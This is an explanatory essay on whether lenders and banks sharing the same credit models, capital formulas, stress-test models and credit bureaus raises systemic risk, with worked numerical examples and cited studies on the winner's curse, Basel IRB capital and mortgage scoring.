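If lenders already buy the same credit files and train their models on data from the same years, moving to a single model may add little systemic risk. This argument could be strongest in recessions, when separate models probably tend to err in the same direction anyway.

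Still, a 26% reduction is large, equivalent to cutting the error variance by 45%. The error is also in the level of default, where machine learning helped less in the Boston Fed's comparison. A vendor's score may therefore rank borrowers much better than the lenders' own models and still fall well short of the break-even.

### One model built from many

A shared model can be better than the separate models it replaces. Hedden and Raghavan propose an ensemble that combines the estimates competing firms would have made separately. They tested this in simulated markets of 1,000 candidates whose true values followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. Each estimate had an error with a standard deviation of 0.5. In ordinary monoculture, all firms used the same estimate for each candidate. In polyculture, each firm used its own, and in the ensemble, all firms used the average of those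 separate estimates.

The ensemble picked the best candidates on average, whether firms hired in turn or all at once. Polyculture did almost as well, and ordinary monoculture did noticeably worse. The ensemble does best because every decision draws on all the information in the market, while a polyculture firm uses only its own.

Averaging the ten lenders' models has a similar effect. If half of their error variance is common and each model can score every lender's borrowers, the average has an error of 0.74 points, which is exactly the break-even. The system as a whole is then as safe as before. The chance that any one lender's defaults exceed its forecast by more than 2 points falls from 2.3% to 0.35%, but when one lender exceeds its forecast by that much, all ten do.

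Hedden and Raghavan acknowledge that an ensemble may be impractical, because someone still has to build all the separate models. Lenders would also have less incentive to improve their own models, since any improvement would help their competitors' decisions as much as their own, so the models in the ensemble might get worse or more alike over time. Averaging also wouldn't protect lenders from a fault in the software that computes the average, or from a wrong entry in the credit file that all the models read.

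### When firms can choose

Firms don't have to use a shared model, and Hedden and Raghavan expect competition to limit the damage. If everyone relies on one algorithm, a firm can profit by finding good applicants the algorithm overlooks. Hedden and Raghavan also point out that Kleinberg and Raghavan found only a modest loss when firms choose a shared algorithm, and only under particular conditions.

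Those who argue that shared models add little harm cite a general limit proved in *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (Robert Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos, 2026). In the paper's model, any number of firms choose among any number of rankings, some private and some shared, then take turns hiring one candidate each. When each firm chooses its ranking for itself, the total value of the people hired is at least half the best total that any assignment of rankings could achieve.

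The proof sorts the candidates whom firms would hire under the best assignment into two groups. When firms choose for themselves, some of these candidates have already been hired by an earlier firm, so their value still counts in the market's total. The others are still available, and a firm that would have hired one of them could switch to the ranking it uses in the best assignment and expect a hire at least as good. Since firms have settled on choices they can't improve by switching, together they must already be getting at least as much value as the available candidates would bring. One of the two groups accounts for at least half of the best total, so the market achieves at least half of it.

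The result requires that a ranking be more likely to put any two candidates in the right order than the wrong one, whatever the order of the rest. Biased rankings weaken the bound. If the right order can be as little as 80% as likely as the wrong one, the bound rises from 2 to about 2.6. With no restriction on bias, the loss can grow in proportion to the number of firms.

A bound of two offers limited reassurance, because the market could still lose up to half of the possible value. Kleinberg and colleagues construct a market in which the loss approaches half as the number of firms grows, although Hedden and Raghavan expect it to be much smaller outside such special cases.

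A more basic difficulty for credit is that the proof assumes no candidate has a negative value, so other hires can never cancel out the value of the good ones. But a borrower who defaults has a negative value to the lender. Enough defaults could wipe out the profit on all the good loans, and then the bound doesn't apply. The measure also includes only average value, so ten steady years score the same as nine better years and a crisis if their averages are equal.

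Competition corrects some errors faster than others. A lender that finds reliable borrowers whom the shared model rejects can start earning interest from them straight away. Competition is slowest to correct the errors that matter most for systemic risk, which occur when all lenders underestimate default probabilities. A lender that notices this can do little except charge more or lend less, and it loses customers to its competitors until a downturn shows that it was right.

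### What a shared model doesn't learn

Hedden and Raghavan consider the strongest objection to monoculture to be that it explores too little. Suppose people arrive one at a time and choose between two options, always taking the one with the better record so far. If the better option has a run of bad luck early on, people stop choosing it and its record never recovers. Everyone sees the same record under monoculture, but under polyculture separate groups keep their own, so the better option is lost only if every group gives up on it. If each of five groups had an independent 10% chance of giving up on it, all five would do so in only one of 100,000 cases.

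Hedden and Raghavan prove that, over a long enough period, monoculture fails to identify the better option more often than polyculture does. Hiring is a little different because firms with jobs to fill must try some lower-ranked people, so they also simulated firms choosing among 100 candidates over 200 rounds. Polyculture still lost less value relative to perfect knowledge, and an observer with all the firms' data would have misjudged fewer candidates at the end. An ensemble lost much less value than either and was about as good as polyculture at identifying the best candidates.

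The concession matters more in credit than in hiring. A lender finds out whether someone repays only by lending to them. If a shared score puts a certain kind of borrower below every lender's cut-off, no lender gets new repayment records that could correct the score. If a few lenders do take the risk, credit bureaus share the results, and the rest of the market could learn from them. Hedden and Raghavan also point out that a little randomness or variety in people's choices can be enough for this learning to happen. But they expect a lending monoculture to keep trying uncertain borrowers only because they assume that lenders, like employers, have a fixed number of places to fill.

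### Whether lenders have a fixed sum to lend

Hedden and Raghavan assume that the total amount lenders want to lend is roughly fixed, and that each borrower can take on only so much debt. If so, a shared model can't exclude more people from credit overall than separate models would, just as a shared hiring model can't reduce the number of jobs.

The comparison between a bank and a college with seats to fill seems weak. Peng and Garg state that the number of matches is constant in their model because both sides prefer any match to none. A bank would rather make no loan than one it expects to lose money on, and it can buy government bonds instead. When more applicants than usual clear its cut-off, it can often raise more funds to lend to them too. A constant number of loans is more realistic for a bank already lending as much as its capital allows, or for an online lender with a set amount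 of investors' money.

The assumption that banks have a fixed sum to lend is least realistic in a slump. A bank can lend less as its capital shrinks, and the borrowers it drops don't necessarily find another lender. Darmouni (2020), in *Informational Frictions and the Credit Crunch*, explains one reason. A bank that has to cut lending after a shock keeps its best customers, so other banks are wary of anyone looking for a new lender. Darmouni finds that this effect explains little of the fall in large US corporate loans made jointly by several banks, but the fall itself is hard to reconcile with a fixed sum.

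Total credit can also shrink when lenders assess borrowers separately. *Bank Credit Cycles* (Gorton and He, 2005) describes banks that choose how much to spend on investigating applicants, with each bank's choice affecting the quality of borrowers left for the others. Their interaction produces periodic credit crunches. This conflicts with the assumption that total credit is fixed, but it also shows that independent screening doesn't guarantee steady lending.

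Hiring data give some idea of what happens when a cut-off rather than a quota determines who passes. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) uses records of 3.4 million applicants from one vendor, pymetrics, which assessed people through online games. Its models recommended anyone who scored above 0.5 and turned down about 42% of applications. Of the people who applied for ten positions, 4% were turned down for all ten. If refusals had been independent and every application had faced the average refusal rate, about 1 in 6,000 would have been.

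Some of that gap reflects differences between applicants, since a weak candidate would probably fail many independent tests too. Bommasani and colleagues found no such gap in an earlier experiment at 108 large US companies, but it used invented applicants whose résumés were meant to be equally appealing. They also ran 939 real applicants through 495 of the vendor's models, and every applicant passed at least 52. People could therefore escape exclusion by applying widely, but they needed 25 applications to bring the risk of failing everywhere below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the models had been independent.

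Hedden and Raghavan would object that passing a first screen isn't the same as getting a job. In lending, though, applicants who clear the cut-off often get the loan, so the evidence may apply better to credit than to hiring.

### Rejected borrowers apply again

Another defence of shared models, specific to credit, is that independent tests can also do harm. Broecker (1990), in *Credit-Worthiness Tests and Interbank Competition*, studied banks that use imperfect, independent tests. As the number of banks grows, more applicants pass at least one test, and the average borrower who gets a loan becomes less creditworthy. Economists call this a winner's curse, because the bank that ends up with a borrower may be the only one that misjudged them.

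Suppose a borrower who will default has a 0.2 chance of passing each lender's test. If all lenders share one test, the borrower's chance of getting a loan is 0.2 however many lenders they try. With five independent tests, it rises to 1 − 0.8⁵, or 0.67. Independent tests also help borrowers who would repay. If each test has a 0.2 chance of wrongly refusing them, a shared test shuts out one in five, while the chance of failing all five independent tests is 0.2⁵, or 0.0003.

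Suppose 900 good and 100 bad borrowers apply. With the shared test, lenders make 720 good loans and 20 bad ones, so 2.7% of loans are bad. With five independent tests, they make 900 good loans and 67 bad ones, so 7.0% are bad. If a good loan earns $300 and a bad one loses $5,000, lenders make about $116,000 in total with the shared test and lose about $66,000 with separate tests.

Shaffer (1997), in *The Winner's Curse in Banking*, worked out how inaccurate a shared test can be and still match the loss rate of n independent tests. If the separate tests are right with probability p for both kinds of borrower, the shared test needs an accuracy β that satisfies

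β/(1 − β) = [1 − (1 − p)ⁿ] / (1 − pⁿ)

For the five lenders above, β is about 0.60. With 20 banks whose own tests are right 90% of the time, β is 0.53, barely better than tossing a coin. But a test that poor would refuse 47% of good borrowers, so an equal loss rate doesn't mean equally good lending.

Broecker's argument and the fixed-places argument can't both fully apply to the same market. If total lending is fixed, second chances don't add bad loans, because lenders must raise their cut-offs to keep the number of loans the same. If cut-offs are fixed, shared models exclude more people. The table shows what happens to the 1,000 applicants under each assumption, and when lenders approve every applicant they expect to at least break even on. It assumes that scores follow bell curves and that interest rates stay the same.

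| What lenders keep to | One shared test | Five independent tests |
|---|---|---|
| The original cut-off | 720 good loans, 20 bad | 900 good loans, 67 bad |
| A total of 740 loans | 720 good loans, 20 bad | 734 good loans, 6 bad |
| Approving anyone expected to break even | 615 good loans, 11 bad | 869 good loans, 20 bad |

The bottom row is probably the closest to how lenders behave. Lenders with independent tests know that some applicants have already failed elsewhere, so they set stricter cut-offs, which removes most of the winner's curse. In this example, bad loans make up 1.8% of the total under the shared test and 2.3% under independent tests, but the shared test shuts out 285 good borrowers and the independent tests only 31.

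Real differences would be smaller, because lenders' tests aren't independent and, as Shaffer notes, rejected applicants eventually give up. However, *Searching for Approval* (Agarwal, Grigsby and colleagues, 2020) estimates a model in which better screening with AI and large datasets could worsen the pool of borrowers. This is likely because a rejection by a more accurate lender reveals more about the person who then applies elsewhere.

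*Adverse Selection in Corporate Loan Markets* (Beyhaghi, Fracassi and Weitzner, 2026) finds evidence of the winner's curse in loans of over $1 million from large US banks to private companies. Interest rates were 0.07 percentage points higher in counties with about six more banks, compared with an average margin of about 1.5 points. The banks' own estimates of the probability of default (PDs) were also higher. So was total lending, which is further evidence that it isn't a fixed sum. Banks don't choose counties at random, but the pattern also appeared in 2016, when new capital charges made the largest banks cut back, and rates and PDs fell where those banks had been most active.

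Most earlier studies did not find higher interest rates where there were more banks. Beyhaghi and colleagues suggest this is because many borrowers in those studies were small businesses, which banks often judge by the owner's commercial credit score. The companies in their data have no such common score. Their explanation fits the idea that shared scores reduce the winner's curse, though they didn't test it directly.

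A shared test can lower average losses and still be wrong for every lender in the same year. Shaffer infers that banks will prefer shared tests more strongly in a recession, when a good borrower whom the test wrongly rejects has the most trouble finding credit elsewhere. In one of Shaffer's examples, 20 banks have their own tests, each 90% accurate. If a tenth of applicants are bad and repay 80% of what they owe, a shared test has to be 89.7% accurate for the banks to earn as much as they do with their own tests. If a fifth are bad and repay only half, the shared test has to be only 53.5% accurate.

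## The case that regulation is the stronger source of sameness

Some critics think that regulation does more than software to make banks act alike, because a regulator can impose the same method on all lenders at once, while a vendor has to win them over one at a time. Their argument dates from around 2000, when the Basel Committee, a group of central banks and supervisors that writes international standards for bank capital, was preparing Basel II. These rules would tie a bank's capital more closely to statistical estimates of its risk.

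### Safe for one bank, unsafe for all

Many banks limited their daily value-at-risk, the loss they estimated from recent price movements that they had only a 1% chance of exceeding. When the estimate rose above the limit, the bank sold assets. Suppose the limit is $10 million and the assets typically move by 1% a day. If daily movements follow a bell curve, the one-in-a-hundred loss is about 2.3% of the assets' value, so the bank can hold about $430 million. If daily movements double to 2%, it has to sell half.

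When a single bank sells assets because its estimated risk has exceeded a limit, it protects itself and barely affects the market. But Persaud, in *Sending the herd off the cliff edge*, which summarizes a prize-winning essay from 2000, argued that the same limit adds to systemic risk when every bank uses it. He imagined a group of banks that all own Korean property and British technology shares. Bad news about the technology shares pushes the most exposed banks over their limits, and they sell both assets at once. Prices in both markets fall, become more volatile and start moving together. These changes raise the estimated risk at banks with smaller holdings, so they sell too.

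As evidence, Persaud counted 78 currency crashes in 72 countries since September 1992, 70% of them in three years. The crashes spread more between countries that shared investors, such as Korea, Russia and Brazil, than between trading partners. This fits his account, but he also describes investors copying one another, so they might have left together even without any formal limit.

Jon Daníelsson, who now warns about shared AI models, made a similar case against the Basel II proposals in *An Academic Response to Basel II* (Daníelsson, Embrechts and colleagues, 2001). He and his co-authors objected that the models treat risk like the weather, which a forecast doesn't change. In markets, people trade on the forecast, and their trades move prices. This matters little in calm periods because different investors' trades roughly cancel out, but in a crisis, investors with similar models all try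 to sell.

Their response cites simulations of a market in which some investors are more willing to take risks than others. Without a value-at-risk rule, these investors buy when prices fall. The rule limits how much they can buy, so shocks become larger and last longer. In some cases the market collapses when it would have survived without the rule. A shared constraint is enough to remove the buyers who would have steadied the market, even if investors use different models and make no forecasting mistakes.

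Their real-world examples provide less evidence about regulation. In October 1998 the dollar fell from 131 to 112 yen in two days, as investors who had borrowed yen to buy dollar assets all tried to close their positions. Hedge funds and ordinary companies had made the same trade as the banks, so bank rules can't have been the only reason for it.

Daníelsson and colleagues also expected Basel II to make lending more procyclical, because required capital would fall with estimated risk in a boom and rise with it in a slump. They still favored regulation that deals with the harm one bank's actions do to others, which no bank has a reason to take into account.

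### The formula that sets a bank's capital

Under the internal ratings-based (IRB) approach, each bank supplies its own probabilities of default (PDs), but regulators supply the formula that turns them into capital requirements. *A stochastic correlation extension of the Vasicek credit risk model* (Bansal, Goud and Majumdar, 2026) traces that formula to a simple model of why borrowers default together. Each borrower's finances depend partly on the economy, which is the same for everyone, and partly on the borrower's own luck. The asset correlation, ρ, sets how much the economy matters. The borrower defaults if the combined result falls below a threshold set by the PD.

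The formula asks how many loans would default in a year so bad that only one in 1,000 would be worse. The capital required for each dollar lent is:

K = LGD × [Φ((Φ⁻¹(PD) + √ρ × Φ⁻¹(0.999)) / √(1 − ρ)) − PD] × M

LGD is the share of the debt the bank loses in a default. Φ gives the probability that a standard bell-curve variable falls below a given value, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. The first term inside the square brackets is the default rate in the very bad year. The formula then subtracts the PD because banks are supposed to cover average losses through loan prices and provisions. M adjusts for longer loans.

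For example, the PD of the furniture maker described earlier rose from 2.5% to 5%. Basel II's standard figures for a large company with an unsecured loan were an LGD of 45% and a maturity of two and a half years. For such a loan, the calculation goes like this:

| Step | PD of 2.5% | PD of 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Asset correlation ρ | 15.4% | 13.0% |
| Default rate in the very bad year | 20.9% | 28.4% |
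| Less the PD | 18.4% | 23.4% |
| Times the LGD of 45% | 8.3% | 10.6% |
| Times the maturity adjustment (1.18 and 1.14) | 9.8% | 12.0% |

On a loan of $1 million, required capital rises 23%, from about $97,700 to $119,900. A bank with $1 billion of such loans and no spare capital would have to raise another $22 million or reduce the portfolio to about $815 million. Under the older approach with fixed charges, the requirement would have stayed at $80,000 per $1 million.

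Capital rises much less than the PD partly because regulators made ρ for companies fall as the PD rises, from 24% for the safest to 12% for the riskiest. If ρ had stayed at 15.4%, required capital would have risen by 41%. The lower ρ reduces the pressure on banks to cut lending in a recession. But research cited by Bansal and colleagues finds that correlations tend to rise in downturns, even though riskier companies have lower ones on average. At a PD of 2.5%, a true correlation of 25% would mean a default rate of about 32% in the very bad year, compared with 21% under the formula.

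An error like that would affect every IRB bank in the same direction, because no bank can choose a different ρ, even if its PDs differ from other banks'. The capital charge for a loan doesn't depend on what else the bank holds, a property that Bansal and colleagues call portfolio invariance. It also doesn't depend on what other banks hold, so a loan to a furniture maker needs the same capital whether one bank lends to the industry or all of them do.

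The IRB capital formula also passes on errors from shared credit models. If every bank's model puts a loan's probability of default at 1% when it is really 2%, each bank will hold about 20% too little capital against that loan. For IRB banks, the dangers from common rules and common models can therefore add up.

### German loans after Lehman

The best evidence that capital rules made banks cut credit together comes from Germany. *Procyclical Capital Regulation and Lending* (Behn, Haselmann and Wachtel, 2016) examines lending around September 2008, when the failure of the US investment bank Lehman Brothers abruptly worsened the outlook for German companies.

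Comparing IRB banks with other banks would have given weak evidence, because IRB banks are usually larger and the crisis may have hit them differently. But German banks were moving to the IRB approach in stages, so when Lehman failed, the same bank could have some loans under IRB and others under the standardized approach, which set a fixed capital charge for these loans. Many companies also borrowed from several banks, so a company could have an IRB loan at one bank and a standardized loan at another.

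After Lehman, required capital for the IRB loans rose by about 0.5 percentage points, while the requirement for standardized loans stayed the same. Behn and colleagues found that the banks reduced the IRB loans by 2.1 to 3.9 percentage points more than standardized loans to the same company. They found this difference even after allowing for companies wanting to borrow less, which should have shrunk both loans by about the same amount, and for some banks being in worse shape, which should have led those banks to cut both kinds of loan.

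As a rough guide, if the IRB loans needed capital of 8% before the shock, a bank with no capital to spare would have had to shrink them by about 6%. The actual difference was between a third and two-thirds of that, which makes sense if some banks had capital to spare.

*Pro-Cyclical Capital Regulation and Lending* (Behn, Haselmann and Wachtel, 2013), an earlier draft, gives more detail, though its estimates differ somewhat from the published ones. IRB banks with less capital than the median cut their IRB loans by 2.9% more than the others did. Banks also cut their larger IRB loans by 9.7% more than their smaller ones. Both results are consistent with banks trying to save capital. The banks could not have moved loans between the two approaches in response to the crisis, because they had agreed with the regulator years before on the order in which loans would move.

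Companies struggled to replace the lost credit. In the draft, companies that had borrowed only through IRB loans lost 5% to 10% more of their total borrowing than companies with only standardized loans. Capital rules therefore affected how much companies could borrow overall, as well as which banks they borrowed from. But a bank that cut its IRB loans may have had more capital left for other customers, so total lending in Germany could have fallen by less than these comparisons suggest.

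The banks in this study used their own risk models, but a common formula turned their separate estimates into a cut in the same kind of loan at the same time. This supports the view that regulation can be a stronger source of sameness than shared software. But the study did not compare the effect of the rules with that of a shared credit model, so it can't show which is larger.

The comparison also complicates the idea that uniform rules are dangerous. The standardized approach was the more uniform of the two because it applied the same capital charge to all of these loans, whatever the banks thought of their risk. Yet the banks cut those loans less. Lending fell because required capital rose with estimated risk, and a rule can be identical for every bank without linking the two.

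### Ratings and mortgage securities before 2008

Basel II let banks that did not use their own models measure risk by the borrower's credit rating. Daníelsson and colleagues doubted that ratings were good enough for this. The agencies often disagreed about the same company and were slow to react to news, and ratings measured the risk of one borrower, not of the whole system. Banks also needed less capital to lend to an unrated company than to one rated BB− or below, which gave the weakest companies a reason to avoid being rated.

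When rating agencies disagree, an issuer can choose the one with the most generous opinion, which can weaken any protection that disagreement offers against monoculture. If the rating determines a bank's capital requirement, the bank gets the lower requirement even if it thinks the rating is too generous. It can hold more capital than required, but competitors that hold only the minimum will then earn more on the same investment.

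Tying capital requirements to credit ratings mattered most for mortgage securities. A rule that US regulators adopted in 2001 required a bank to hold capital of 1.6% against a mortgage security with one of the two highest ratings, compared with 4% against an ordinary home loan it kept. So a bank could cut its requirement by more than half by selling mortgages and buying highly rated securities backed by similar ones. Many banks' capital calculations therefore depended partly on the rating agencies' opinions of those securities.

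Before 2008, banks and rating agencies commonly used a model called the Gaussian copula to value or rate securities that repackaged mortgage bonds and other debts. A copula is a formula that combines separate probabilities into the probability of several things happening together. The Gaussian version uses bell curves, and its simplest form is the model behind the IRB formula. Its most important input was again the correlation between defaults.

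Suppose an investor buys the safest slice of a large pool of loans, which loses money only if more than 20% of them default. The average default rate is 5%, and the calculation ignores anything lenders might recover. The model then gives these results:

| Correlation between borrowers | Chance that the safest slice loses money |
|---|---|
| 5% | about 1 in 8,800 |
| 20% | about 1 in 43 |

The loans are equally likely to default in both rows, but the safest slice is about 200 times as likely to lose money in the second. A credit model that predicted each borrower's probability of default perfectly would not reveal this difference. Anyone who estimated the correlation from years when house prices rose everywhere could easily have picked a number that was too low, and others who used the same model and years would have made the same mistake.

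The limits of a single fixed correlation were already known. Bansal and colleagues cite papers from 2004 and 2005 that let the correlation vary so that the model could better match market prices and produce more joint defaults in bad times. Still, the episode is only partly evidence against regulation, because private firms chose the copula themselves and the capital rules then rewarded banks for relying on ratings that the copula had helped produce.

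### Copying the Fed's stress-test models

A newer worry concerns the Federal Reserve's stress tests. Each year the Fed uses its own models and data from the banks to project how large US banks would fare in a severe hypothetical recession. The further a bank's capital ratio falls in the projection, the more extra capital it must hold. The largest banks must also run their own tests of the Fed's scenarios, using their own models.

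For years, banks had only partial information about the Fed's stress test models, and in December 2024 they sued for more openness. The Federal Reserve's *Enhanced Transparency and Public Accountability of the Supervisory Stress Test Models* (2025) proposed to publish full documentation every year and to invite comments on the scenarios and on any important change to the models. According to a Federal Reserve staff memo (2025), the documentation would generally include each model's equations, variables and coefficients. A bank could then closely estimate what the Fed would project for the bank's loans.

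Governor Michael Barr voted against the proposal. In *Statement on Proposals to Enhance the Transparency and Public Accountability*, Barr (2025) expected that if the tests became routine, banks would spend less on their own risk management and more on passing the Fed's test. He warned that "a 'model monoculture' may develop that undermines our ability to understand growing risks." He also thought banks would crowd into the types of asset that the Fed's models treat most favourably.

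Suppose two kinds of loan are equally risky, but the Fed's model projects losses of 4% on one and 6% on the other. A bank that moves $100 million from the second to the first lowers its projected losses by $2 million, and its required capital by roughly the same amount. With the coefficients published, every large bank can find the same saving. If they all take it, more of the system's money is in one kind of loan, and the mistake in the Fed's model becomes more costly.

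Barr noted that the new mortgage model has been simplified and no longer allows for losses to differ between regions. If banks copied it, they could all miss a housing slump concentrated in a few states, even the banks that hold most of their mortgages in those states.

His two warnings are in tension. To exploit a mistake in the Fed's model, a bank needs a better estimate of its own, so at least some banks would have to keep independent models rather than copy the Fed's. But both kinds of bank could end up holding the same loans, because the loans chosen to exploit the mistake would also look the safest to a bank that had copied the model.

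The Fed argues that publishing its models lets banks see what determines their capital, so they can plan better and then lend more. GARP (2026), an association of risk managers, reported that Michelle Bowman, the Fed's vice chair for supervision, said secrecy could also leave capital requirements out of line with actual risks. Outside experts can find errors in a published model that the Fed's staff have missed, which is a real benefit if a secret model would otherwise set the wrong capital for every large bank.

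Daníelsson and colleagues anticipated this trade-off in 2001, although they were discussing a regulator that publishes banks' combined holdings. They argued that publishing this information could prevent a crisis that starts from ignorance, but would also make banks think more alike and so worsen any crisis that did occur.

On 30 September 2026 the Fed voted 6–1 to adopt the changes, as Campbell (2026) reported in *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios*. The final rules are close to the 2025 proposals, according to 鲍's Chinese report, *美联储6比1投票通过压力测试改革*, and Barr again cast the only vote against. From 2028, a bank's requirement will depend on the average of its last two results. The Fed expects this and the other changes to halve the yearly swings in required capital without materially changing its overall level. The Federal Reserve (2026) has kept existing requirements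 in place until 2027, when it can recalculate them with models that take account of public comments.

The Fed first published the full documentation in October 2025, so it is too early to know whether banks' own models are becoming more like the Fed's, as Barr warned they might. If he turns out to be right, the decision to publish will be hard to reverse because banks will already have seen the coefficients.

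### When banks' models disagree

Supervisors have complained for years that two IRB banks can assign very different risk weights to similar borrowers. Differences in the banks' business don't fully explain the variation. A risk weight is the percentage by which the rules scale a loan before applying the basic 8% capital requirement, so a low one saves a bank money. Such wide disagreement between banks that follow the same rules seems to be evidence against the claim that the rules make them alike.

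But banks can disagree about how risky a borrower is and still agree that the risk has risen. Suppose three banks lend to the same large company and estimate its PD at 0.5%, 1% and 2%. A recession then doubles all three estimates. With the same formula and standard figures as before, their capital requirements change as follows:

| | PD before | Capital before | PD after | Capital after | Increase |
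|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Bank A** | 0.5% | 5.6% | 1% | 7.4% | 33% |
| **Bank B** | 1% | 7.4% | 2% | 9.2% | 24% |
| **Bank C** | 2% | 9.2% | 4% | 11.2% | 22% |

A supervisor who compares the banks at either date finds a wide and apparently unexplained gap. Yet all three need at least a fifth more capital in the same year, so they have the same reason to lend less. The bank with the lowest estimate faces the largest proportional increase. Daníelsson and colleagues similarly reported that common ways of calculating value-at-risk could give answers that differed about fivefold, but they still worried that banks using such models would sell at the same time.

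This answers the objection for procyclical lending, but less fully for shared mispricing, where the level of the estimates matters. If some banks' PDs are too high and others' too low for unrelated reasons, the errors partly cancel across the system, as in the ten-lender example. Disagreement then protects the system, and IRB produces more of it than a single official table of risk weights would.

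The protection is smaller if banks differ mainly in how far they have pushed their estimates down. A lower PD reduces required capital, so every IRB bank has an incentive to err in the same direction. A supervisor could not tell whether this is happening from the spread in risk weights alone, and would have to compare the estimates with later defaults over a period long enough to include a recession.

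Attempts to reduce the spread in banks' estimated probabilities of default (PDs) can also create more sameness. A bank that learns its PDs are far from its competitors' may move them closer to the average even if they were right, and a minimum risk weight gives the same capital charge to loans that banks would otherwise have treated differently. Reducing dispersion therefore requires the opposite change from reducing monoculture, at least for the level of PDs.

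### Whether explaining refusals narrows the choice of model

Bank capital rules don't apply to online lenders that take no deposits, but rules on explaining refusals often do. In the United States, a lender that turns someone down must give the main reasons or tell the applicant how to get them. The lender can't just say that the applicant's score was too low.

Explaining a refusal is fairly easy with a traditional scorecard. The lender can see how many points the applicant lost for each attribute and report the largest losses, such as those for a recent missed payment. In a gradient-boosting model, the effect of a missed payment can depend on income, existing debts and many other inputs. Lenders can divide the final score among the inputs, but two reasonable methods of doing so can produce different main reasons for the same refusal.

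A cautious lender might respond by using fewer inputs, by constraining its model so that an extra missed payment can never improve the score, or by buying a score that comes with a list of reasons. The first two choices make lenders' models more alike in form, but lenders can still train them on different customers and weight the inputs differently. Buying a score does much more to create a monoculture, and it probably appeals most to small lenders that can't afford to defend their own models.

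However, the rules don't require a particular type of model. Some lenders already use gradient boosting rather than simple scorecards, even though they need to explain their decisions. Large language models are harder to use because the reason one gives for refusing an applicant may be convincing but not be what determined its answer. A lender that has to justify its refusals would be safer using the language model to extract facts from documents and a simpler model to estimate the risk of default.

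For now, the claim that these rules narrow lenders' choice of models is an inference from lenders' incentives. It would be stronger if lenders under stricter explanation rules used a smaller range of models than similar lenders elsewhere. Even then, the rules would probably explain why lenders choose the same kinds of model more than why they cut credit in the same month. The capital formula explains that timing much better.

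## How many lenders depend on the same suppliers?

The disagreement over how much harm shared credit models do is partly about how much lenders have in common and how much of that is new. The answer differs by stage of the loan. American mortgage lenders mostly use the same three credit bureaus and the same two underwriting programs, and until 2026 most of them also had to use the same credit score. Generative AI also has few suppliers, but lenders still seem to use it mainly for work other than deciding who gets a loan.

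### Three bureaus behind every mortgage

The United States has three national credit bureaus: Equifax, Experian and TransUnion. A lender that wants to sell a mortgage to Fannie Mae or Freddie Mac must buy the borrower's file from all three. The Federal Housing Finance Agency (FHFA), which regulates Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, kept this requirement when it changed its credit score rules (FHFA, *Credit Scores*, 2026).

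Each bureau sells a third of the files in this market, but every loan depends on all three. A coding error at one bureau, like the one at Equifax in 2022, can therefore affect all of these applications.

Buying three files also limits the damage from an error at one bureau, because mortgage lenders commonly use the middle of a borrower's three scores. Suppose the scores are 655, 660 and 668, and an error cuts the 660 to 635. The middle score falls by only 5 points, to 655. Card companies and car lenders often buy a single file. The same error would lower the score by all 25 points for lenders that buy from that bureau, but would not affect those that buy from the other two. Neither arrangement helps with information missing from all three files, such as a debt that nobody reports.

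FHFA has considered accepting two credit files instead of three. *Pulte targets FICO ‘monopolies’ while lenders shift to VantageScore* (Bolivar, 2026) reports that the option was still open in late October 2026. If lenders spread their purchases evenly, each bureau would then supply files for two-thirds of loans. *Pennymac adopts VantageScore as bi-merge debate heats up* (Finkelstein, 2026) cites a Bank of America Securities analysis that found using two bureaus raises consumers' scores under either scoring model. One possible reason is that lenders could leave out the least favorable file.

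### A second mortgage score

FICO scores are also widely used outside mortgage lending. Around 2022, FICO claimed that more than 90% of top lenders used its scores, though that figure doesn't show how many relied on them alone.

For decades, mortgage lenders that sold loans to Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac had to use scores from a single model, Classic FICO. This supports the view that rules do more than software to make lenders alike, but the same rule-makers are now loosening the requirement. In 2022 FHFA approved two newer models, FICO 10T and VantageScore 4.0. A pilot of VantageScore with 50 lenders began in May 2026, and on 9 September Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac opened it to every lender they buy from. Lenders can now choose between VantageScore and Classic FICO for each loan.

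VantageScore's share has grown quickly from a low base. It accounted for about 6% of new business at both companies in the third quarter of 2026, according to filings described in *FICO loses ‘meaningful’ market share to VantageScore in the third quarter* (Kingsley, 2026). *VantageScore captures over 20% of mortgage securitization market* (Rodriguez, 2026) reports VantageScore's own figures, which show its share of mortgages packaged into bonds rising from 5% in September to more than 20% in October. Part of that increase came from a 29% fall in total volume. The value of loans using VantageScore rose from $3.5 billion to $9.56 billion, which would have been only about 14% of the market if total volume had stayed the same.

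VantageScore appeared in a much higher share of applications: 37% of the conventional ones that lenders created in September in Desktop Underwriter, Fannie Mae's program. (Conventional mortgages are those without government insurance.) An application can include both scores and the loan can still be priced using Classic FICO. Pennymac, one of the largest lenders, requires both scores on the VantageScore loans it buys from other lenders, Bolivar reports. But applications come weeks before loan sales, so the 37% may also be an early sign of further growth.

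FICO 10T will arrive later. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac aim to take the first pilot loans in December 2027 and open the model to all lenders in September 2028 (Once, 2026, *FHFA sets target of September 2028 for full rollout of FICO 10T*). *FHFA clears the decks for FICO 10T implementation and Classic FICO retirement* (Baynes, 2026) links the rollout to the end of Classic FICO, although FHFA had not set a retirement date as of early October. The Federal Housing Administration, which insures mortgages for the government, will accept both newer models from January 2027.

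### When lenders pick the better score

FHFA's original plan, announced in 2022, would have required lenders to supply both new scores with every loan, so Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac would have seen where the two models disagreed. Under the current rules, a lender can compare the scores and send the more favorable one, much as a bond issuer can choose the agency that offers the highest rating.

A borrower's FICO score and VantageScore can differ considerably. An executive at United Wholesale Mortgage told Once's publication about borrowers with a FICO score of 642 and a VantageScore of 708. But a loan originator Once quotes says people with long credit histories, like her, tend to score lower on VantageScore. A lender that chooses a score for each loan can use VantageScore for the first group and keep Classic FICO for the second.

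This choice can make borrowers look safer than they are, even if both models are accurate on average. Suppose each score differs from the borrower's true score by a random error with a standard deviation of 20 points. If the two errors have correlation r, the higher score is too high on average by:

20 × √((1 − r)/π)

With r = 0.8, the average overstatement is 5 points. On the invented scorecard from earlier, a borrower with a true score of 655 has a probability of default (PD) of 1.9%, but a lender that sees a score of 660 would price the loan for a PD of 1.6%. If the errors are unrelated, the average overstatement rises to 11 points. The gain from choosing between the two scores is therefore larger when they are more independent.

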